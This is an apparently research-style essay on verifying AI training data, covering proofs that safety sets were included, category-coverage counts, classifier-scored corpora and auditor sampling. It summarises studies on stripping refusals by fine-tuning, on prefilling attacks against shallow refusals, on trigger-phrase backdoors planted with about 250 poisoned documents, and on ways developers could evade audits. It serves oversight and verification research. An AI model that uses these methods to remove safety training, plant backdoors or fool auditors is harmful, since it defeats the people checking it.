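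Undeclared additions are harder to find, since the auditor can't measure M for examples it has never seen. The researchers added 50% more web text, or 5% of code from GitHub, to a single segment, and the overfitting test detected neither. But both additions made the weights move unusually far in that segment, and retraining it exposed the difference. A modest addition to a few segments would escape both checks.

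A developer might also invent a training history that ends at the right weights. To counter this, Choi and colleagues derive the starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset, so changing one example changes both. The overfitting and ordering checks together require the auditor to do about 1.3% as much computation as the original training run, not counting any retraining.

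That takes far less computation than a training proof, but the auditor has to see the data, the code and the checkpoints. The guarantee is also statistical, and its inventors call the method an opening proposal that others may break. Membership inference attacks, a related method, guess from a finished model whether a record was in its training data. Sharma raises a stronger objection to these attacks, which is that nobody can put an upper limit on their false positive rate without a comparison model trained without that record. Checkpoints ease this problem because the checkpoint just before a training segment is a rough substitute for a model not trained on that segment's data.

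The test would probably be weaker for safety sets than for pretraining data. Safety sets are small, and developers often train on them for several passes and use them late in training, at a low learning rate. Choi and colleagues report that the effect weakens near the end of training as the learning rate falls, and they expect training for many passes to require adjustments. The method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own training text during training, so nobody can fix the data in advance.

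### How much safety data it takes

Even if a developer overcomes all of these problems and proves that training included an approved safety dataset, whether this should reassure anyone depends on how much the dataset changes the model and how long the change lasts.

A small amount of safety data can have a large effect. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi and colleagues (2023) added safety examples to the data they used to teach LLaMA models to follow instructions. A few hundred examples, about 3% of the mixture, made the models substantially safer without noticeably reducing their general ability. With too many safety examples, the models began to refuse harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones. These models are small and old by current standards, so we can't assume the 3% figure holds for a frontier model.

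This result is partly good news for proofs of inclusion. An approved set can affect a model without making up most of its training data, and an outside body could read a few hundred examples in full. But a few hundred examples would be a tiny share of a mixture of two million, and the experiment does not show whether the number or the share matters more. A developer that wanted the signature but did not want its model to refuse requests could add other data until the approved set had little effect, and the claim of inclusion would still be true.

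The form of the examples matters too. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answer. If an attacker can get the model past an opening such as "I cannot help", it often continues with the harmful content. Training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn back to a refusal made models more robust. An authority that reads a safety dataset before signing it could check for such examples, which a program that only looks for refusals at the start of each answer would miss.

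### How long the effect lasts

Further fine-tuning can remove the effect of safety data. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. Fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful content also weakened its refusals, but less. So a developer could unintentionally undo part of a model's safety training by later teaching it something else.

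This is a serious problem for claims like ZKPROV's. A model could be trained on an approved set of 200,000 examples, then on ten more that undo much of what it learned. The overfitting test would be unlikely to find those ten, and a proof covering only the training before them would still be valid for the earlier weights.

The effects of pretraining data may last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models resisted attempts to teach them the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. To verify that data had been filtered this way, an auditor would need evidence that certain text was absent, which a proof of inclusion cannot give.

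Including particular documents in pretraining can also change how a model behaves. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice and colleagues trained models of the same size with extra synthetic documents about AI systems. Documents in which the systems behaved well reduced the models' misalignment score from 45% to 9%, while documents about badly behaved systems raised it. Later training to make the models useful assistants reduced these differences but did not remove them.

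A full training proof is least practical for pretraining. The overfitting test is better suited to this stage, since Choi and colleagues designed and tested it on pretraining runs. If the developer shared the approved documents and the checkpoints, an auditor could sample the documents and look for the jump in overfitting at the checkpoints where the developer claims to have used them.

### Stronger claims about inclusion

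A developer with a training proof could prove more than inclusion with little extra work, because the proof already establishes which examples were used in each training step and in what order. Four additions would make the claim more informative.

The simplest predicate would set a minimum number of passes, requiring every approved example to appear in at least, say, three training steps. A developer that registered 200,000 examples and used only 500 could not satisfy it. The protocol in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, which proves LoRA fine-tuning, already includes counters that enforce data quotas for each pass.

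Requiring a minimum share of safety data in the mixture guards against dilution. The predicate should measure that share in answer tokens, because the loss counts only those. A short refusal contributes far less to training than a long essay, so refusals that make up 3% of the examples might make up well under 1% of the answer tokens. The over-refusal that Bianchi and colleagues saw is a reason to set a maximum share too.

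Position in the run matters because later training can weaken what came before, but putting the safety set last is not enough. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, sometimes almost to zero, and examples used there barely move the weights. One way to combine share and learning rate would be to add up, over all steps t,

```
dose = Σ η(t) · a(t)
```

where η(t) is the learning rate and a(t) is the fraction of answer tokens in that step that came from the approved set. A program can compute this easily from the declared run. Nobody appears to have measured how well it predicts a model's refusals, and it would be a poor guide if the examples were near-copies of one another, so an auditor would have to calibrate it by experiment first.

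The most valuable addition is a proof that no training came afterwards. Fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo a model's refusals, so the other three predicates give little assurance without it. It is also easy to check once the training proof exists, because the developer only has to show that the commitment to the weights at the end of the proved run matches the commitment to the released weights. This covers only the developer's own copy, and anyone who downloads an open model can still fine-tune it.

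Many honest developers could not make this claim, because they use reinforcement learning after fine-tuning on demonstrations. They could prove the later stages as well or, if that is impractical, measure refusals on the final committed weights. Measuring would show directly whether the refusals had survived the later training, without a proof about the safety set.

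## Proving that every harm category is covered

A developer can prove that it trained on an approved safety set even if the set contains nothing about fraud. An auditor worried about such gaps needs a claim about coverage, for example that training used at least 500 examples in each of fourteen harm categories.

### Counting examples by category

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a way to count examples as training uses them. Each leaf of its Merkle tree is a hash of a prompt, its answer and metadata such as the source, licence and policy tag. Because the hash covers the metadata, the developer can't relabel an example after committing to it. The published formula doesn't include a secret random string to prevent people from guessing short examples from their hashes, so a developer of safety data would need to add one.

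The protocol sorts examples into bins with a matrix M, a table of zeros and ones that has a row for each bin and a column for each example. For each training step t, a list e(t) has a 1 for every example the step used and a 0 for the rest. Multiplying M by e(t) gives the number of examples the step took from each bin. The proof adds up these numbers over an epoch (normally one pass through the data) and checks that

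```
Σ M · e(t) ≤ γ
```

where γ lists the quotas. The developer can keep e(t) secret, in which case the auditor learns only that the totals respect the quotas.

This inequality sets an upper limit. In the published experiments, the quotas capped medical examples at 600 per epoch and safety examples at 1,800. A developer that used no safety examples at all would satisfy them. A claim about coverage needs a lower limit, λ:

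```
Σ M · e(t) ≥ λ
```

Suppose a safety set has six examples, of which three concern biological weapons, two concern cyberattacks and one concerns fraud:

```
            x1  x2  x3  x4  x5  x6
weapons      1   1   1   0   0   0
cyber        0   0   0   1   1   0
fraud        0   0   0   0   0   1
```

A short epoch has two steps, each with two examples. If the first step uses x1 and x2 and the second uses x3 and x4, the category totals are 3, 1 and 0. These totals satisfy upper limits of 3, 2 and 1, although the model never trained on the fraud example. A lower limit of 1 in each category would rule this out. If the second step had used x4 and x6 instead, the totals would be 2, 1 and 1, which satisfy both sets of limits.

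The published proof could enforce a lower limit without new cryptography, although the paper does not describe this. The epoch uses four examples, so "at least one about fraud" means the same as "at most three about anything else". The developer would add a row to M with a 1 for every example outside the fraud category and set its quota to 3. In the first run above, that row would add up to 4, so the proof would fail.

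The proof needs to count the examples used in training, because the committed set contains a fraud example and a count over the whole set would have passed. *FairZK* (2025), a system for proving facts about a model's fairness, counts over a committed dataset. It counts the members of one group from a column of labels and subtracts that number from the total to get the other. A developer could do the same for a safety set, but the count alone would not prove that the released weights were trained on examples from each category.

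### How reliable the published timings are

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports that no run exceeded a quota. Each LoRA step took 16.8 seconds at an inner width of 8 and 31.2 seconds at a width of 16. Hiding which examples each step used raised the time at width 8 to only 17.9 seconds. Merging 10,000 step proofs took 8.7 minutes on four graphics processors, and a laptop checked the final 4.1-megabyte proof in 181 milliseconds.

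These figures are all self-reported. The work appears to have no peer-reviewed version or independent replication, and its page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, links to no code. Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. One pass, or epoch, over the 200,000 examples in the English mixture takes 3,125 steps at 64 examples per step, but the proof for an epoch covers 10,000 steps. The reported 16.8 seconds for a batch of 64 would also be a large improvement on the 122 seconds Liao and colleagues needed for a single example on a 3-billion-parameter model, unless the model in this work, which is unnamed, was very small.

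The scholarship is also a reason for caution. The related-work section digresses into Wi-Fi sensing and medical applications, and the bibliography lists four authors for *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023), but only one of them worked on it. None of this affects the counting method, which readers can check on paper, but the timings are weak evidence of how long it would take to run.

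### Checking proportions by other means

Duddu and colleagues wanted developers to be able to show that a group makes up a required share of their training data. They considered zero-knowledge proofs to require too much computation for training neural networks and tested three other methods. They used small models and properties such as the share of women in census records. They presented a shorter version of the work at the security conference ESORICS in 2024.

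The method that needs the least computation infers a group's share of the training data from the finished model's weights. The auditor trains many small models on its own data, some with the required share and some without, and then trains a classifier to tell them apart by their first-layer weights. Duddu and colleagues set the false acceptance rate at 5%. The classifier accepted every compliant model when the required share of women was 0% or 100%, but only 13% of compliant models when it was 50%, even though shares of 40% and 60% also counted as compliant.

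A cheating developer could fool the classifier by adding a little noise to the model's first layer and retraining the other layers to restore accuracy. Duddu and colleagues trained the classifier to resist this attack and concluded that it was robust, but in their results for the census data, it still wrongly accepted up to 35% of the altered models.

The cryptographic method uses secure two-party computation. The developer splits every number into two random-looking shares that add up to it, and sends one share to each of two servers run by independent companies. The servers count the group and train the model together, without either one seeing the data. This method makes no errors as long as the servers follow the protocol and do not combine their shares. The count needed 0.01 gigabytes of traffic, but training a small network took 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic.

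The hybrid method starts with the classifier and lets a rejected developer ask for the cryptographic check. This clears the developers that the classifier wrongly rejected and keeps false acceptances at 5%. The average overhead is that of the cryptographic check multiplied by the share of developers rejected. At a required share of 50% women, the classifier rejects well over 80% of compliant developers, so the hybrid saves little. Alternatively, the auditor can hold false rejections at 5% and run the cryptographic check on a random sample of the developers that passed.

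The classifier that infers training data from weights did best at 0%, which is useful because the auditor mostly wants to know whether a harm category is missing. However, the census experiment only had to separate 0% from 10% or more, while a harm category might make up 1% of a safety set. The auditor would also have to train many language models to build the classifier. The cryptographic results are more useful here. They suggest that counting labels takes little computation and that nearly all the computation goes into linking the counted data to the model.

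### Who assigned the labels

All these methods count labels that somebody has already assigned. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the developer writes the policy tags. If it tagged 500 bread recipes as "biological weapons", the proof would still be valid. Research on training proofs generally does not address this problem. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), which certifies claims about a model relative to a committed dataset, excludes forged datasets from its threat model. It assumes that the dataset is authentic and describes this assumption as consistent with earlier work on training proofs.

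Label errors do less damage to a proven minimum than to a proven maximum. If the labellers overlook some fraud examples, training used more of them than the developer proved, so the minimum still holds. Only examples wrongly labelled as fraud weaken the claim. When the developer proves a maximum for forbidden material, every overlooked example is left out of the count, so the true amount may exceed that maximum.

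One remedy is for an independent person to read each example and sign its hash together with a category. The proof then checks the signatures, so the developer can't move a label to another example. The labeller could also sign a single root over all the labelled examples, as the authority in ZKPROV signs a description of a whole dataset. The auditor has to trust the labeller's judgement and independence. At a minute each, reading 200,000 examples would take one person about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. The developer also has to show the labeller its entire safety set, which it may have wanted to avoid.

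Running a public labelling model inside the proof would keep the examples secret from everyone outside the company. The proof shows that the model assigned a given label, but the label may be wrong. The developer can also test examples on the public model beforehand and keep harmless ones that it mislabels as questions about weapons. Researchers who label data with models sometimes check the results themselves. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), the researchers needed sets of harmful requests that belonged to one category and not another, so they had a model classify the requests and then checked by hand that none from the unwanted category remained.

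Random spot checks require much less reading. The developer commits to a separate list for each category, and the auditor then picks positions at random and asks to see the examples there. If a fraction f of the labels in a list is wrong, the chance that n random examples are all correctly labelled is about

```
(1 - f)^n
```

If 5% of the labels in a category were wrong, an auditor who read 59 randomly chosen examples from it would have a 4.8% chance of finding no errors. So an auditor who finds none can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the category's labels are wrong. If the proof shows that the category contains 500 examples, the auditor can then be equally confident that at least 475 are correctly labelled. For fourteen categories the auditor would read 826 examples, which takes about 14 hours at a minute each and reveals 0.4% of a set of 200,000.

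Spot checks probably give the most assurance for the effort of the three, and they combine well with a labelling model. The model labels every example, and the auditor checks a sample to measure how often the model was wrong on this particular set. If the developer had selected examples to exploit the model's mistakes, the error rate would be unusually high.

### Near-copies

Even correct labels are weak evidence of coverage if the examples are near-copies, like the respelled anthrax question in the earlier hypothetical case. Comparing hashes would not reveal them, since each spelling has its own hash.

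A diversity condition would require the examples to differ in meaning. One way to define it uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If every embedding E is scaled to length 1, multiplying two of them entry by entry and adding up the results gives 1 for identical texts and lower values for less similar ones. The developer would select k examples from each category and prove that, for every pair in the selection,

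```
E(xi) · E(xj) ≤ τ
```

where τ is an agreed limit. The copies of the anthrax question have almost the same embedding, so only one of them could be in the selection. With k = 200 there are 19,900 pairs, and with 768 numbers per embedding the comparisons take about 15 million multiplications. Running the embedding model on each example inside the proof would cost much more. A developer could still push copies apart by adding unrelated paragraphs to them, but an auditor who read a random sample would notice.

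Some evidence suggests that variety within a category improves safety. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 50 and 1,000 safety examples. They scored the model's answers to 700 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (severe harm). One comparison was between training on the most typical safety examples in each category, meaning those closest to its average embedding, and training on random examples from each category.

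Typical examples worked better in small sets, scoring 1.23 against 1.32 at 150 examples (lower is better). They worked worse from 250 examples upwards, scoring 0.60 against 0.53 at 1,000. A few typical examples may teach the basic behaviour quickly, while a larger set may need variety to keep improving the model. But Pham and colleagues ran the typical selection only once at each size, so chance could explain part of the difference.

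### Does coverage predict refusals?

Pham and colleagues also tested whether balancing the categories helps. They drew safety examples from a pool of 2,483, either at random or evenly across harm categories that a language model had assigned. A third method also drew evenly, but only from examples in which the answer refuses a harmful request. Without any safety examples, the fine-tuned model scored 2.37.

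| Safety examples added | Random | Even across categories | Even, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Balancing the categories lowered the score by 0.16 at 150 examples and made no difference at 500. Going from 150 random examples to 500 lowered it far more, by 0.84. This is weak support for requiring equal numbers in each category, but it doesn't show that coverage is unimportant. The experiment didn't deliberately leave out any category, and a random draw from a mixed pool probably includes most of them, so the comparison was between even and slightly uneven coverage.

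The last column suggests that a predicate should count harmful requests paired with refusals, rather than everything with the right category label, but this would not suit all developers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes OpenAI's method of training models to give whatever help is safe instead of simply refusing, and a predicate that counts refusals would miss many of those examples. More than half of the paper's safety prompts belonged to a single category, "Illicit", yet the new method kept or improved safety in all four categories compared with refusal training. This is at most a hint that uneven data can work, because the experiment compared training methods, not mixtures of categories.

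What the proof establishes depends heavily on the list of categories. With only four categories, a developer could meet the minimum for "Illicit" with examples about shoplifting and include none about nerve agents. The auditor should therefore agree on the list with the developer before the developer commits to its data, and the list should be detailed enough to separate the harms that matter most.

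Research on the inner workings of models gives some idea of what would happen if a harm category were missing. If a model represents harm in one general way, refusals learned in some categories should carry over to others. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* tests a related idea by removing weights selected using requests from one category, then checking how the model responds to another. According to its full title, the same mechanism produces harmful answers across types of harm.

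*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) reports that each harm category also has its own signal, which remains after subtracting what the category shares with harm in general. These signals could make a model refuse, though the effect varied between models. The experiments covered three models of similar size and one list of categories.

These results suggest that a model with no fraud examples in its safety set would still refuse some requests for help with fraud, but perhaps less reliably than a model trained with such examples. Both studies examined models' internals, so neither measured how large the loss would be. A more direct experiment would leave out one category at a time, retrain the model and measure its refusals in the missing category. Repeating this with 10, 50 and 200 examples in that category would show where the benefit levels off, and the auditor could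 set the lower limit there. Pham and colleagues found that most of the improvement came within the first 500 examples, or about 36 for each of fourteen categories, so useful minimums may be quite low for a model of that kind.

Languages and phrasings are harder to cover. The matrix M can have a row for any combination, such as questions about fraud asked in Portuguese inside a short story. But fourteen categories, ten languages and five styles of phrasing make 700 bins, and reading 59 examples from each would mean reading 41,300. Users will also invent phrasings that nobody put on the list. To find out whether a model refuses in Portuguese, it is probably easier to test the finished model than to prove how many Portuguese examples it trained on.

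## Proving how a public classifier scores the hidden data

Counting examples by category requires labels, and nobody hand-labels the hundreds of millions of documents in a pretraining corpus. A public classifier, a program anyone can download that flags text on some subject, could score the documents instead. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a system for verifying pretraining. One part of it would let a developer promise in advance that a classifier will flag no more than a set share of its data, and then prove this without showing the auditor any documents. The system is still a design, although they measured some of its overhead.

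### Sampling inside the proof

The claim about data would work roughly as follows:

1. The developer builds a Merkle tree over its documents and publishes the root, along with a hash of the classifier and a limit on the share it may flag.
2. The auditor picks positions in the list at random.
3. Inside a zero-knowledge proof, the developer opens the documents at those positions and runs the classifier on each one.
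4. The proof gives the flagged share of the sample, and a statistical inequality turns this into an upper bound for the whole corpus.

In the spot checks on category labels, the auditor read the sampled examples. Here the classifier scores them instead, so the sample can be much larger and the proof reveals only the result.

As in any commit-then-challenge test, the auditor must choose the positions after the developer publishes the root. Deriving them from the root, as ZkAudit can do for its training order, would be unsafe because the developer could keep redrawing one random string until the sample looked clean. If the test wrongly passes a bad corpus once in a million tries, this would take a million tries on average, which a computer can make quickly.

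### What a sample of 10,000 can establish

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues name Hoeffding's inequality for the last step but give no sample sizes for this claim. If the classifier flags a share s of k random documents, then the share p that it would flag in the whole corpus satisfies

```
p ≤ s + √( ln(1/δ) / (2k) )
```

except with probability δ. With 10,000 samples and δ set to one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8 and the square root comes to 0.026. So if the classifier flags 1% of the sample, the auditor can conclude that it would flag at most 3.6% of the corpus.

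The margin of 2.6 percentage points stays the same when the classifier flags nothing, so a developer whose corpus contains no flagged text could prove by this method only that the flagged share is below 2.6%. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every possible share, including one half, where random samples vary most. This makes the bound much looser than necessary for rare material, which is what an auditor of dangerous text cares about.

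An exact calculation, with the same formula as the spot checks on labels, does much better. Setting (1 - p)^k, the chance that all k samples come out clean, equal to δ gives

```
p ≤ 1 - δ^(1/k)
```

which is 0.138% for the same 10,000 samples. If the classifier flags five of them, the exact bound rises to about 0.25%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues already use the exact formula in another part of their design, to decide how many entries of a matrix to check, so a developer could use it for documents too.

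| Random samples | Hoeffding margin | Exact bound if none flagged | Flagged documents that could remain in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 points | 1.4% | 1.4 million |
| 10,000 | 2.6 points | 0.14% | 138,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.8 points | 0.014% | 13,800 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 points | 0.0014% | 1,380 |

The bound also covers only what the classifier flags. If the classifier misses one harmful document in five, the harmful share could be a quarter higher than the table shows, or more if the developer deliberately chose documents it misses. The bound also counts documents regardless of length, so 138,000 documents could be short forum posts or whole textbooks. Cutting the corpus into equal-length chunks before committing to it would solve that problem.

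### Why 138,000 documents may be too many

A bound on the share is not enough, because at least one kind of harm doesn't depend on the share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

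With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made almost no difference. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

A random sample of 10,000 documents from a corpus of 100 million has only a 2.5% chance of including any of those 250. For a 95% chance, the auditor would need to sample about 1.2 million. The problem gets worse as corpora grow, because a fixed percentage allows more documents while the attacker still needs only the same few hundred. The classifier would also have to detect the poison, and one trained to flag dangerous biology would not be expected to flag random tokens.

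The backdoor in this experiment made the model produce gibberish, which is simple and not very dangerous, and more complex backdoors may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, continued training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Even so, an auditor shouldn't take a low flagged share as evidence against backdoors.

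### Scoring a whole safety set

The same attack works on fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

Suppose a developer has a safety set of 100,000 examples and the auditor samples 10,000 of them. If the classifier flags none, the set could still contain about 130 examples it would flag, at the same one-in-a-million error rate. That is too many, because ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals in the experiment by Qi and colleagues.

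A set of this size is small enough to score in full. The prover would run the classifier on every leaf of the tree and prove that it flags none of them, or at most a specified number. This removes sampling error, so a single bad example would be as easy to detect as a thousand.

The time and money needed depend heavily on the proof system. Xia and colleagues list 803 seconds for proving one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model. If that time falls in proportion to model size, a classifier with 400 million parameters would take about 25 seconds per example, or 690 processor-hours for the whole set. This would cost about $1,400 at the $2 an hour that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume. But they also cite an older system, ZKML, that needed about an hour for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. At an hour per example, the set would take more than 11 years on one machine.

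By the more favourable estimate, scoring 100 million pretraining documents in full would cost $1.4 million, which a frontier developer could afford. Scoring ten billion would cost $140 million, more than many training runs, so sampling would be hard to avoid.

Choosing a classifier is harder for a safety set than for a pretraining corpus. A safety set is full of questions about weapons and fraud, so a classifier that flags dangerous subjects would flag nearly all of it. The classifier has to flag answers in which the assistant complies with a harmful request. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o for this in their experiments. Only OpenAI has that model's weights, so an auditor would have to use a smaller open classifier, which would probably make more mistakes.

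### Linking the corpus to the trained model

The result describes a committed list of documents, whether the developer samples its corpus or scores all of it. The rest of the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is meant to show that the developer trained the model on that list.

Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a full specification of the training step. The auditor commits to a secret random seed. During training, the developer's processors hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step and add the hashes to a running chain. Meanwhile, a network tap, which the auditor attaches to the cables between the machines, hashes the traffic they carry. When training ends, the auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals the seed, which determines the steps, layers and matrix entries to check. The developer repeats those computations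 and proves that the results follow from the specification and match both the chain and the recorded traffic.

The tap matters because the developer produces everything else. Without it, a developer could invent a consistent set of hashes for a training run that never took place.

This design would check the floating-point arithmetic that processors normally use, whereas ZkAudit has the developer train in whole numbers. The training run must therefore be repeatable to the last bit. Ordinary training is not, because processors add long lists of numbers in whatever order the pieces arrive, and floating-point rounding depends on that order. Forcing a fixed order slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 processors by 1.6% with inputs of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% with inputs of 8,192. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate a total overhead of 2% to 10% for a model the size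 of Llama 3.1 405B, excluding some arrangements of processors that would need new software.

Checking steps at random has the same weakness as sampling documents at random, which is that it can easily miss rare violations. If 1% of the steps in a run are false and the auditor checks 1,000, the chance of missing all the false ones is about 1 in 23,000. If only one step in 100,000 is false, the auditor has only a 1% chance of finding it, and that one step can contain ten harmful examples. The tap would detect an extra step, because it counts the messages between machines, but a declared step that used the wrong examples would go undetected unless the auditor happened to check it.

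The tap also doesn't capture traffic inside a single machine, so a developer could finish the recorded run, copy the weights to one eight-processor server and fine-tune them there. To rule this out, the auditor would have to compare the final commitment with the released weights.

#### What the design leaves out

The design covers only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It excludes mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected parts of the network. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that such models are increasingly important among frontier models.

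It also excludes reinforcement learning. The developer could commit to the prompts beforehand but not to the answers the model will write, so a classifier would have no complete corpus to score. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds used to generate the answers, so that the developer can reproduce the answers during an audit. They would start with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule determines whether an answer earns a reward, so nobody has to verify a separate reward model.

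This omission is serious for safety claims, because a proof about pretraining would leave out much of the training that determines how the finished model responds to harmful requests.

### The dispute over feasibility

Baker and colleagues considered zero-knowledge proofs in their study of how states could verify an AI treaty. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that Baker's team judged the method promising in principle but impractical at frontier scale, because it would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000 and reveal the model's architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues agree that this is true of existing systems, but argue that the added cost comes from proving every operation in whole-number arithmetic and that a different design could avoid it.

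Their own figures show that much of the saving comes from checking very little of the training run. They estimate that proving one full step of a 405-billion-parameter model would take seven hours on 1,024 processors and cost about $14,000. In a run of 100,000 steps with a budget of $100 million, each step costs $1,000. The proof would therefore cost 14 times as much as the step, even though it checks only a sample of the entries in each matrix. Proving all 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion. The audit they recommend would cost $326,000, but it includes only ten full steps and many smaller checks of single layers and operations.

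The two estimates therefore conflict less than they appear to. Proving an entire frontier training run remains unaffordable, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They propose recording the whole run and proving small parts of it, so the auditor would probably catch widespread cheating but miss a single bad step. Their answer on confidentiality is better, because the auditor would see only a hash of the specification and could infer little beyond the model's approximate size and number of layers.

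Both groups also depend on hardware that nobody has finished developing. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, one of which uses network taps, and they list both the taps and the analysis of the intercepted data as open problems. They expect states could get around the hardware-based layers until researchers make substantial progress on such problems. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need the same kind of device and have no settled way to match the bytes on a cable to the numbers in a model.

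They estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. They think the riskiest is a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the backward pass that computes the gradient. If they can't solve it, they say, they could have to redesign the whole protocol.

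At one point they write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof for a model with a million parameters or more. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Kaizen proved training steps, including the backward pass, for an image network with 10 million parameters. In their detailed description of the problem, they make the narrower and more defensible claim that nobody has proved backpropagation for a full language model in native floating-point arithmetic. Neither Kaizen nor VeriLoRA does this. The milestone they set is a proof for a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with at least a million parameters and a gradient that matches the processor's result bit for bit.

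36 months looks optimistic, given how far that milestone is from 405 billion parameters. But a developer could use existing methods to prove how a classifier scores a committed corpus, and leave proving the corpus's link to the weights for later.

### Does filtering the data change the model?

Proving the classifier's scores for the data is worthwhile only if those scores can predict something about the model. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that they can, from an experiment that removed dangerous biology from pretraining data.

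They trained the models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some on unfiltered data and others on filtered versions. To build the filter, they had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on subjects related to biological threats. A document containing two or more of these terms was either removed immediately or sent to a small neural classifier trained to distinguish threat-related biology from ordinary biology and other text. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of the terms and needed no further check. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

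Testing real knowledge about weapons would be dangerous, so O'Brien and colleagues used a public set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, against 25% for guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer options alone, and also ran a harder test in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that test, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance, with no apparent loss of general knowledge.

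O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning, which went through the same 24,453 documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the filtered models' knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those other methods, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

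#### What this means for a proof

The strictest filter in the experiment used only the keyword list. Proving that no document contains two listed terms needs no neural network, so it would cost a developer far less than a proof that runs a classifier. The two-stage filter would also be cheaper to prove than a classifier alone. If the proof ran the classifier only on the 8% of documents that failed the keyword test, the estimate for 100 million documents would fall from $1.4 million to about $120,000, plus the cost of hashing and searching every document.

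The fine-tuning attack also gives a rough idea of how much leftover text an auditor could tolerate. Its 305 million tokens equal about 0.055% of the 550 billion used in training. To bound the flagged share at that level, the auditor would need about 25,000 clean samples from a corpus cut into equal chunks, which is a practical number. The comparison is rough, because text spread through pretraining may teach a model more or less than the same text in a short burst of fine-tuning. But it suggests that sampling is much better suited to checking that a body of knowledge has been removed than to searching for a backdoor, since a model needs a lot of text to learn virology but only 250 documents to learn a trigger.

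An auditor might still ask whether resisting 10,000 steps is enough. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms. Their attack took 17 hours on two processors, and running it for longer would cost an attacker little. They think an attacker would have more trouble obtaining good training documents, since the question set's makers spent more than $200,000 producing it and the documents behind it.

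Filtering fails when the prompt supplies the missing information. The filtered models answered well when given an abstract containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could make up for much of what it never learned. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

### Later results

Other researchers have since supported the main finding for language models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that Rathi and Radford found that undoing filtering takes orders of magnitude more computation than undoing later interventions. The 2026 study itself trains protein models of several sizes on data filtered to different degrees and measures how hard it is to restore the lost ability. An auditor would need this kind of experiment on language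 models to set the limit on the flagged share without guessing.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model on a corpus filtered to remove medical knowledge, and also repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at medicine. With a billion parameters, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical text to bring this model up to the level of one trained on unfiltered data as they needed after filtering alone.

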